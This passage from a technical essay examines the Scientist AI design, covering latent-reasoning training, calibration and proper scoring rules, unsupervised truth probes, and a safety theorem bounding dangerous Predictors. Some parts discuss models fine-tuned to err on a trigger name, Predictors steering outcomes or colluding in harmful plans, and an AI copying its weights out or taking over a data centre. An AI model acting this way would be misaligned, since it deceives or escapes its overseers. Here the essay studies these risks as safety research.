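Zhu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning could run to about 8,000 tokens. The reward combined the original model's probability for the text with a check of the final answer. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the larger model scored 48.4% with this method, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, another common algorithm that maximizes reward. But PPO scored higher on the 2024 AIME, and both PPO and GRPO scored higher on the 2023 AMC. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave the method's solutions nearly twice the diversity score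 of PPO's.

To keep training stable on such long texts, Zhu and colleagues divided each text's log-probability by its length. This has a side effect that matters for an Explainer. Setting their modified loss to zero and solving for the sampler gives

$$q(y) = p_{ref}(y)\; e^{\,|y|\,(\beta \hat{r} - \log C)}$$

where y is the solution, |y| its length in tokens, p_ref the original model, r̂ the rescaled reward and β a constant. The length now appears in the exponent. Two solutions with the same reward but different lengths get different boosts, so the samples no longer follow the posterior that the original reward defines. For contest mathematics this may do no harm. An Explainer whose samples are supposed to reflect probabilities would need another way to stabilize training, or a correction afterwards.

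Other researchers have trained models with latent variables but without a GFlowNet. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) store one line of reasoning for every training question. At each step the model writes a new line of reasoning, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the known answer. The model then trains on the stored reasoning that is correct. If the model were held fixed, repeating this process for long enough would yield exact posterior samples. The earlier method STaR trains only on newly found correct reasoning, so it tends to neglect hard questions, while this method can keep training on their old solutions. On GSM8K it did better than both STaR and fine-tuning on reasoning written by people.

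All of these reasoning methods need questions with known answers. The method in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) needs only text, which is closer to Scientist AI's situation. It treats a web page as the compressed result of somebody's thinking and tries to reconstruct the missing background and steps. The researchers continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. Trained on the pages alone, the model solved 5.7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. It solved 25.4% when GPT-4o-mini had inserted the missing thoughts, and 19.4% when GPT-4o-mini had instead paraphrased the pages as step-by-step reasoning. The stronger model's help therefore accounts for much of the gain, but not all of it.

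In a second set of experiments, the small model wrote the thoughts itself. For each passage, it drew several candidates and selected among them using a method that approaches sampling from the posterior as the number of candidates grows. It then trained on the selected thoughts and repeated the cycle. The model improved over at least three rounds and benefited from drawing at least four candidates. These results show that expectation-maximization on ordinary text works at a small scale. However, the latent variable is the reasoning that led an author to write a passage, so a mistaken author's reasoning would explain a mistaken passage very well.

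### Theories in a prompt

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) searches for explanations without changing a language model's weights. The system plays a text game in which water makes seeds grow, a grown plant feeds a small herbivore, and two plants feed a big one. One copy of Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, proposes theories of the game in plain English. Another copy gets a theory in its prompt and predicts the outcome of each action. The theory's score is the probability that the second copy gives to the outcomes that occurred.

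The search uses the Metropolis algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program always accepts a new theory that scores higher than the current one. If the new theory makes the observations half as probable, the program accepts it half the time, so the search can escape some dead ends. A third component explores the game to collect new observations, and one version of it earns rewards for finding outcomes that the current theory predicts badly.

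Levy and colleagues assume that all theories are equally probable before seeing evidence, but in practice the model that proposes the theories supplies a prior. The more often it proposes a theory, the more chances that theory has to be accepted, and a theory it never proposes can't be accepted. Phan and colleagues use this effect deliberately by proposing from the prior and accepting according to the likelihood.

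Without a theory, the predictor's top three predictions never included the right outcome when something grew. With theories found through the reward for surprising outcomes, the top three included it for 74% of growing plants, 29% of big herbivores and 2% of small ones. Fine-tuning the predictor on the same observations gave 100% for all three.

When Levy and colleagues rephrased the game's observations, the versions that relied on plain-English theories did worse on the growing events than the fine-tuned model, though one might expect the opposite. Every version that relied on theories fell to zero on these events, while the fine-tuned model fell to 7% for plants and 21% for small herbivores but kept 67% for big ones. The theories often contained examples copied in the old wording instead of general rules. A more capable model might well find better theories, and Levy and colleagues suggest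 a preference for shorter ones. But a latent statement in natural language isn't necessarily an abstract explanation, because a list of examples can also score well.

### What the pretrained start does for the search

All these methods can learn only from explanations that a person or a model has produced. In Phan and colleagues' procedure, a model that reaches the right answer with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to find an acceptable line of reasoning. That is a hundred attempts if p is 1%, and a billion if p is one in a billion. A network with random weights would need far more.

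Even a pretrained start may not be enough. Hu and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with fewer worked solutions in the replay buffer:

| Numbers in the sum | Empty buffer | 10 solutions | 25 solutions | All 50 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.6% | 58.6% | 48.8% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 40.7% |

With an empty buffer, the trained sampler did no better on the longer sums than GPT-J before training, which solved 6.4% of those with four numbers and 3.2% of those with five. Hu and colleagues suspect that good solutions were too hard to find. That is probably part of the reason, but the model was already finding some. Another reason is that the reward was higher for empty repetitions than for correct working, and a sampler without examples had little to steer it away from them. In the film-review task with ten labels, starting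 without prepared explanations lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 64.7%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning.

The same pretrained model can also limit the search, partly through the score. R(Z) includes the language model's prior, so an explanation to which the model assigns a trillion times less probability than a rival must make the observation a trillion times more probable to score equally. More training cannot remove this handicap because it is part of the target. In the random-number task, the target was a uniform distribution that did not depend on GPT-J, and fine-tuning removed almost all of the model's bias toward particular numbers. This kind of training can therefore overcome inherited biases, at least when the target is independent of them and the sampler can try every possible output.

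The sampler can try all 101 numbers during training, but it can't try every possible sentence, so the starting weights limit the search even if the score is perfect. Tempering helps only a little. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and a single alternative has the rest, a temperature of 2 raises it to about 0.03. An explanation that needs ten such tokens in a row still has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Hu and colleagues call exploration an open problem, especially for more complex hidden texts.

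Scientist AI partly remedies this by forcing the explanation "The claim is true", which works like a worked solution placed in the buffer because the network does not have to find the explanation. This rule covers only what somebody has already claimed. If nobody has ever written down the right explanation of a set of measurements, the Explainer has to compose it, and a model that has learned which sentences people usually write may take a very long time to generate it.

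## Fine-tuning a language model to estimate whether statements are true

After an Explainer proposes an explanation, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true, whereas Hu and colleagues used the probability that people would write it. Researchers can extract an estimate of whether a statement is true from a pretrained language model, and fine-tuning can bring these estimates close to the observed frequencies. It is harder to tell whether the estimates follow the truth or the opinion of a well-informed writer, because the two usually agree.

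### A popular falsehood

Many people have falsely written that humans use only 10% of their brains. A good base model may well continue "Humans use only" with "10%", just as it continues a flat-Earth thread with claims that the Earth is flat.

Adding "True or false?" after the claim helps, because the model then predicts how writers answer that question, and most people who discuss the claim in that form know it is a myth. If 95% of them answer "False", the model should give "True" a probability of about 0.05. But the model is still predicting what writers would say, so a prompt that resembled a website selling memory courses would raise that probability.

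### Turning a text predictor into an estimator

The simplest estimator uses the words "True" and "False". After the question, a language model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so some of it goes to words such as "Well" or "Probably". Rescaling the two relevant numbers gives an estimate q:

$$q = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If "True" gets 0.03 and "False" gets 0.27, q is 0.1.

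A developer can instead attach a new output to the network. At each token, the network computes lists of numbers called activations, which encode the text so far. The new output multiplies the activations h at the last token by weights w, adds a constant b and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A sum of −2.2 again gives a probability of 0.1. The new weights start with no connection to truth, so they have to be trained on labelled examples. Using the word "True" instead requires fewer examples because the word already has a meaning to the model. However, that meaning comes from how people use the word, and they call many things true that they merely believe.

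Fine-tuning on the correct word uses the same loss as pretraining. The only difference is that the word should come from somebody who has checked the statement, rather than from whoever wrote the text.

### Why honest probabilities score best

To train an estimator, one needs a penalty for each stated probability. Two penalties are common, with y equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

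$$\text{log penalty} = -\,y \ln q - (1-y)\ln(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{Brier penalty} = (q-y)^2$$

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70% for the statement "The bridge will reopen by June", meaning that of a hundred statements with equally good evidence, seventy turn out to be true. The table compares an estimator that reports 0.70 with one that reports 0.99.

| Stated probability | Log penalty if true | Log penalty if false | Average log penalty | Brier penalty if true | Brier penalty if false | Average Brier penalty |
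|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.294 |

The overconfident estimator does better whenever the bridge reopens, but it loses more in the other 30% of cases than it gains. If r is the share of such statements that are true, the average Brier penalty works out as

$$r(1-q)^2 + (1-r)\,q^2 = (q-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

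The last term does not depend on the estimator, so the penalty is smallest when q = r. For the log penalty, the slope with respect to q is (1 − r)/(1 − q) − r/q, which is also zero only when q = r. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if reporting the true probability gives the best average score.

The log penalty grows without limit as a wrong estimate approaches certainty, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. This difference matters if the model also chooses the answers that it rates. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state a confidence with each answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the log penalty would be a bad substitute. If a model is right with probability p and reports p, its average reward with the Brier penalty is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is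 never negative. With the log penalty and p = 0.5, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, for which the reward is 0. A Predictor doesn't have this problem because its statements come from a user or from the Explainer.

Some models state their confidence in words, and they can be trained by applying a scoring rule directly to those words. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier penalty to the tokens that express confidence, and proves that a model minimizes its expected penalty by putting all the probability on the token nearest to the true chance of being correct. If the tokens go up in steps of 10% and the true chance is 62%, the model should always write 60%.

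These proofs all take the labels as given. They show that a proper scoring rule gives the best average score to estimates that match the labels' probabilities, whoever supplied the labels. If the labels come from volunteers, 30% of whom believe the claim about the brain, the best estimate is 0.3, whether or not the claim is true.

### What pretrained models already offered

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. The letters helped because a model could choose an option with a single token. Without them, a model divides its probability among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every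 other way of giving the same answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated.

The models could also assess their own answers, though they tended to rate these too highly. They did better when the prompt contained several of their answers to the same question. The team then trained an added output on trivia to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On mathematics and programming questions, this output could partly separate those the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. A Predictor trained on verified facts in a few subjects might be similarly miscalibrated in others.

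Evidence is mixed on whether calibration improves with scale. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that size had little effect on the calibration of base models when their free-form answers were grouped by meaning. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A small model can get more questions wrong and still be calibrated if it gives its answers lower probabilities.

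The same work compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example instructions were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), was badly miscalibrated. DPO makes the answers that raters prefer more probable than the ones they reject. Ordinary next-token training uses a proper score, the log penalty, but DPO does not. This is a good reason to start a Predictor from a base model, as Bengio prefers. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that even models trained on human feedback became fairly well calibrated after a single temperature adjustment, so the miscalibration may be easy to correct.

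A model can be well calibrated on exam questions whether its probabilities refer to the truth of an answer or to what people have written. Printed answers to exam questions are usually right, so a model can do well by predicting what was printed. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their question as one about accepted truth "according to humans".

### Calibration without knowledge

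Researchers often summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a DPO-trained model had an error of 0.195. Adjusting its temperature reduced this to 0.113, and fine-tuning designed to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024.

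However, an estimator can have zero calibration error without being accurate. When the researchers trained a model on calibration error alone, it learned to guess at random. Its accuracy was 25%, and its calibration error was almost zero because its confidence was equally low.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a less extreme case. On a dataset of humorously edited headlines, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.329. Fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy cut the error to 0.031. The Brier score improved from 0.337 to 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 obtained by answering 50% every time. The original confidence had done little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the corrected confidence reflected this.

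Fine-tuning can also teach a model to sample in given proportions, which matters more for the Explainer. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to draw from mathematical distributions and found that they then sampled more faithfully from distributions they had not seen, including in natural-language tasks. Those tasks specify the distribution in advance, whereas the Explainer has to estimate the probability of each explanation itself.

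### Learning from events that have already happened

Forecasting questions have labels that do not depend on anyone's opinion at the time. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. One question was whether the report for March 2026 would show that US consumer prices had risen at least 4.0% in a year. The model received only information from before a cutoff date, and a separate system determined the outcome from later news.

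For each question, the model wrote eight lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The program scored the eight forecasts and made the model more likely to produce the reasoning behind the better-than-average ones. Turtel and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model because it would have kept the model closer to its starting point but made it less accurate. There is particular reason to leave it out when training an estimator that starts from a text predictor, because the penalty would pull the estimator's probabilities back towards their starting values.

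The comparison covered five proper scoring rules on 965 new questions. The table shows three of them, including Beta(8,8), which gives most weight to probabilities near one half. The ranking column gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. The top row shows results for a forecaster who knows only that 28.5% of the test events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Ranking |
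|---|---|---|---|
| Says 28.5% every time | 0.204 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Model before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained with the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Trained with Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Before training, the model's Brier score was 9% better than the constant forecast's. Training with the Brier score raised this advantage to 19%. The model's ranking improved much less than its calibration, so it seems mainly to have learned to state better probabilities. Some of the gain may have come from learning that most of the events people ask about do not happen, since only 27% of those in the training set did. Independent replication would be valuable because three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions, and most of the comparison rests on one training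 run per scoring rule.

This training fits the central condition of the Scientist AI design because the events had already happened, so the model's forecasts could not affect them. It uses reinforcement learning, which LawZero wants to avoid, but a developer could train an added output on the same outcomes without reinforcement learning.

Forecasting also provides better evidence about truth than an exam does. Nobody had published the outcome at the cutoff date, so the model could not repeat it. The model might still compute what an expert forecaster would say, but if experts were systematically wrong, training on the outcomes would move it away from their opinion. This correction works only where outcomes become known, which took 7 to 90 days in these experiments. The reason a minister resigned may never become known, and researchers would have to test whether skill at forecasting carries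 over to such questions. The outcomes here came from news reports, which are reliable about election results but less so about motives.

### Looking for truth in the activations

If a network already represents whether a statement is true, a small classifier called a probe might read this from its activations, ignoring the network's output. Probing is one approach to eliciting latent knowledge, the general problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.

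Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a probe in 2022 that needs no labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe how it works. For each question, the researcher makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the activations at the last token of each. Subtracting the average of each group removes most of the difference between the two words themselves. The probe then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two texts opposite and confident scores. If q⁺ is its score for "Yes" and q⁻ its score for "No", the loss is

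$$\big(q^{+} - (1 - q^{-})\big)^2 + \min(q^{+}, q^{-})^2$$

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Truth satisfies the condition because one of two contradictory answers is right and the other wrong.

Other features satisfy it equally well. Suppose the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes. The text that ends in "Yes" then agrees with Alice, and the other disagrees with her. A probe for Alice's opinion can give the two texts scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on every question and achieve the same loss as a probe for truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method picks up a character's opinion in this way.

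In 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues studied "quirky" models, which they had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on labelled examples could often recover the right answer from a model's activations even when the model wrote the wrong one. This is encouraging for developers who have reliable labels, but these models had learned their errors in a short fine-tuning run, on top of knowledge they already had. If an error pervades the pretraining text, the activations might not contain the correct answer.

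### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a different way to do without labels, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which a base model can predict each label from all the others. For claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ in a dataset D, the score is

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims in } D)$$

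The search starts by randomly labeling a few claims, typically eight, and then adds more claims one at a time. It corrects contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked "True", and keeps a new label if the total score improves. It sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

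The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after this training. It also gives results for the probe without labels, for fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o, and for fine-tuning on reference labels. The reference labels are the correct answers in the first two tasks and a single human judgement per example in the third.

| Task | Probe without labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
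| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, where misconceptions are common? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had trouble reproducing the method. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples, although Wen's team confirmed the settings. Much simpler methods did nearly as well as correct labels on small datasets. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's own first answers, with contradictions removed, was almost enough to achieve this. With over ten times as much data, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the simpler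 methods mostly improved it less or not at all.

A flaw in the test may also partly explain the TruthfulQA result. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its country's government, and all the answers in one group are wrong. Under the consistency rule, the answers in such a group are either all true or all false, so the algorithm can use one obviously wrong answer to infer that the others are wrong too.

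### Truth or a well-informed author

The prompts in Wen and colleagues' experiments end with "I think this Claim is", followed by a label. Taken literally, this means the method searches for the labels that a person with consistent opinions would give. More than one such person is possible. For example, the claims might be that humans use only 10% of their brains, that they use nearly all of them, that red enrages bulls, and that bulls barely see red. A sceptic would label these false, true, false, true, while a believer in popular myths would label them true, false, true, false. Both sets of labels are free of contradictions, and within each set, every label helps to predict the others. Which set is chosen depends on which author the base model can predict more easily.

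On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues' method evidently labelled statements as a sceptic would. But it did no better than chance when they defined better poems as those that mention the sun, because nothing in the base model connects the sun with good poetry. The method can recover only a concept that is already prominent in the model.

In another experiment, the method was about 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, while human judges were 60% accurate. Its estimates were therefore not limited to what those judges would have said. But many people mention their sex in what they write, so the model could have learned this skill in pretraining by predicting authors. The skill does not require an estimate that departs from everything people have written.

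Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when another feature of a statement is more prominent than its truth. They asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters which of a set of statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact were correct. Nearly all the methods that used no labels for the task itself gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions combined many probes. In a separate test on maths solutions, adding a remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, while adding extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 for most.

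The political result is partly due to the model's limited knowledge. A small model may not know whether a senator quoted the right budget figure, but the senator's wording often reveals their party. A larger model might do better. Canavan and colleagues also did not fine-tune any models, and they replaced ICM with a related method that needs less compute, so their results do not apply directly to a Predictor trained on outcomes. They do show that a method can score well on standard benchmarks while following the wrong feature.

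The methods were also overconfident about claims that had no factual answer. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, the scores for the political claims were spread almost as widely as those for the maths. Good estimates would have stayed near the middle. Bengio and colleagues restrict their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, so a Predictor would need some way to recognize claims that are neither.

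A decisive test of whether a model estimates truth or expert opinion would use questions on which well-informed people were wrong. Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but bacteria turned out to cause many of them. A model trained only on earlier medical writing would give the bacterial explanation a probability near zero if it estimated expert opinion. If it estimated the truth, the probability might also be low, because the evidence was thin, but over many such cases its estimates should be better calibrated than the experts'. The test would not be fair for existing language models, because their training data already includes the later corrections.

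### What coherence adds

Even without labels, an estimator can contradict itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 that a factory leaked solvent, and says that a nearby well is contaminated with probability 0.9 if there was a leak and 0.1 if there was not. The probability that the well is contaminated must then be

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

If the estimator answers 0.1 when asked about the well directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong, and we can tell this without testing the water. Bengio and colleagues' training objective penalizes such inconsistencies among the latent statements, so an explanation that sounds convincing but does not support its conclusion would raise the loss.

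Checking whether probabilities are coherent can reveal some forms of imitation. Suppose one writer believes that the factory leaked and that a lorry spilled its load, a second believes only in the leak, and a third believes only in the spill. A majority accepts each event, but a majority rejects the claim that both happened. An estimator that confidently reported the majority view might assign 0.95 to the leak, 0.95 to the spill and 0.05 to both happening. These probabilities are inconsistent, because if two events each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that both happen must be at least 0.90.

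An estimator that reported the share of writers who accept each claim would give two thirds, two thirds and one third. Those numbers are coherent, as are the beliefs of any writer who reasons carefully from false premises, so checking the relations between statements can't show whether the estimates are accurate. That requires observations, such as a sample from the well. Enforcing coherence can then change the estimates for the leak and anything else connected with it, by amounts that depend on the conditional probabilities linking them. For example, someone who thinks the laboratory fakes its results can read the same report without changing any estimates.

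A fine-tuned Predictor starts with the language model's version of those links. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes training for coherence as favoring the answers that are simplest under a prior given by the pretrained model. It recommends pretrained models as the prior because they are the best available approximation of the process that generated the data, which for human writing is people deciding what to write.

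## The case for training from scratch

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the safety guarantees require a network that starts from random weights, so they don't apply to a Predictor fine-tuned from a pretrained language model. He thinks such a Predictor would probably be fine anyway, depending on how much fine-tuning it gets.

Bengio's argument starts with an untrained network, whose answers are noise and would add up to a difficult and harmful plan only by extraordinary luck. Training makes the network more capable, but it also penalizes departures from the Bayesian posterior, and a Predictor would have to depart from the posterior a great deal to help such a plan succeed. He concludes that we are protected from anything a random network could achieve only by a fluke. The argument cannot start with a language model, because a language model can already invent a cover story and stick to it.

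Bengio and colleagues give a different reason in the July 2026 safety paper. They infer that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained model because it has to learn what factual statements mean from contextualized data, but they do not explain the inference. Presumably they worry that a language model has been trained on "The Earth is flat" only as something people write, and may continue to interpret it that way. The paper's main theorem concerns the starting weights more directly, and its definitions show what would be lost by starting from a pretrained model.

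### Training that ignores consequences

One premise of the theorem is consequence-invariant training, which means that the effects of the Predictor's answers must not feed back into the objective, the update rule or the choice of checkpoint.

Suppose a newspaper asks a Predictor whether a bank will fail. If the newspaper prints "90%", customers may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Training that scored the Predictor on what happened next would reward it for causing the event it forecast. Scientist AI instead trains the Predictor on a fixed set of past records. The Predictor can learn from earlier bank runs that forecasts sometimes start them, and it can estimate what would happen if the newspaper printed a given number. The bank's outcome may be added to the dataset for a later training run as an ordinary record, but nobody may use it to choose between Predictors.

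Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which relabels futures that are equally probable given the past. For example, if a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow, one can swap heads and tails in every statement about the toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled copy alike at every update. A process that favored Predictors whose answers led to heads would not be consequence-invariant, because the swap would reverse its preference. The swap does not change the Bayesian posterior.

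In their example of how this limits steering, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. The prior treats left and right alike. If an invariant Predictor gives a 60% chance of a step right at position 3, it must give a 60% chance of a step left at position −3. It therefore can't push the marker towards position 5 from both sides, though it could still push the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

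Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also note that the protection depends on how many of these exchanges can be written as questions to the Predictor. That may be a serious limit. An event such as an AI system taking over a data centre has equally probable counterparts, but most are probably arbitrary combinations of outcomes that nobody could describe in a sentence.

### The safety theorem

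The theorem applies to a harmful event H that the designers choose, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. If the odds are 1 to 999 with a system that never answers and the limit allows them to double, a Predictor that raises them to 3 to 999 is dangerous. These odds come from the ideal posterior, so a hazard doesn't count if there is no sign of it in the data.

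The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into narrow bands of equal width. Two Predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate, but they may make errors on quite different questions.

Let μ be the initialization distribution, which gives the probability of each possible Predictor before training, and let ν_t be the distribution after t training steps. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under μ. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. For every band B, these definitions give

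$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \le C_{bad}\;\mu(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \le C_{bad}\,R_{shell}$$

Each band thus satisfies the same limit, and so does their average, weighted by the share of trained Predictors in each:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{bad}\,R_{shell}$$

That is the whole proof. The table applies it to invented numbers.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per billion | Dangerous after training, per billion | Increase | Share of trained Predictors |
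|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 1× | 10% |
| Middle | 1 | 5 | 5× | 30% |
| Low | 4 | 12 | 3× | 60% |

Here R_shell is 4 in a billion and C_bad is 5, so the bound is 20 in a billion. The true figure is 8.9 in a billion. Moving Predictors from the high band to the low one does not weaken the bound, because C_bad only compares Predictors that are about equally accurate.

The theorem also requires absolute continuity, which means that training never gives positive probability to a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. If it did, no finite C_bad would work, because multiplying zero by it still gives zero. Even a random start may violate this condition, because common recipes set some weights to exactly zero and training then moves them.

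LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem multiplies two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues argue separately that both are small, so the theorem alone does not establish this claim.

### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

Their illustration is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 is

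$$(10^{-2})^{10\,000} = 10^{-20\,000}$$

Bengio and colleagues present the 1% as illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the fraction depends heavily on that assumption. A network that had learned the single rule "This chatbot's replies are safe" would make all 10,000 mistakes. If one network in a million had learned that rule, the fraction would be at least 10⁻⁶.

An appendix makes the argument geometrically. Think of a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d independent directions, of which m matter for the harmful plan. A randomly pointing arrow has on average a share p = m/d of its squared length in those directions. The probability that the share reaches some larger value v is at most

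$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2}\left[v \ln\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]\right)$$

With a million directions, 10,000 of them harmful, and a plan that needs half the error's squared length to lie in the harmful directions, the limit is about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. With 20 directions, one of them harmful, it is about one in 4,000. The limit therefore depends heavily on how many ways the errors can vary independently. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so its errors can probably vary in far fewer independent ways than there are questions. Bengio and colleagues add that dangerous errors would be more common if they lay in directions that barely affect the loss.

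The case for a small C_bad is that training is not aimed at finding dangerous Predictors. It could still find them by accident if a quantity that guides training, such as gradient size, were correlated with danger. The paper suggests checking whether such quantities can predict which of several equally accurate Predictors would be dangerous.

### What a pretrained start changes

Bengio and colleagues do not work out the theorem for a Predictor initialized from a pretrained model. Their appendix includes a term called initialization distortion, which measures how much more probability the starting distribution gives to dangerous Predictors than a neutral one would. The only departure from neutrality they discuss is a network whose first answers are all close to one half. They do not mention language models as a starting point in their conclusion or their list of future work. One can still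 apply their definitions to a fine-tuned Predictor, but the result depends on what one counts as the start.

Suppose μ puts all its probability on the downloaded checkpoint. Only one band then contains anything, and the dangerous fraction in it is either 0 or 1. If the checkpoint is dangerous, the bound is at least 1 and rules out nothing. If it is harmless, R_shell is 0, but the theorem stops applying at the first update, because that update produces a Predictor that had zero probability under μ, which violates absolute continuity. The bound therefore doesn't show that training can't make the Predictor dangerous.

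A developer can avoid starting with this failure by keeping the language model fixed and training only a new output with random starting weights, but training can still introduce it. If the output reads 4,096 activations, the chance that its random starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.5 with any given direction is below 10⁻²⁰⁰, so hardly any of these Predictors would start out reading, say, the opinion of a character who plays down risks. Training then moves the output toward whichever direction fits the data best. If that direction is such a character's opinion, almost every run will find it, and C_bad will be enormous.

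Another choice is to add a little random noise to every weight of the checkpoint. If the noise is Gaussian, every region of possible weights has nonzero probability, so the formal condition can hold. But the noisy copies are nearly as capable as the original, so Bengio's argument that a random network cannot pursue a plan does not apply to them.

Coordinated errors are also more likely when training starts from a language model. In a random network, 10,000 errors in the same direction would be a coincidence. But a language model has already learned to write as a company spokesperson who plays down every complaint about the product. If the fine-tuned Predictor answered questions about the chatbot as its maker's spokesperson would, that one inherited habit would produce all the errors. If a tenth of the noisy copies did this, the initialization distortion would cancel almost the entire exponent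 in a figure like 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise, as Ash and Adams did with image classifiers, would not restore a random start, because it keeps much of what the network has learned. More noise would eventually destroy the habit, but also the knowledge the developer wanted from the language model.

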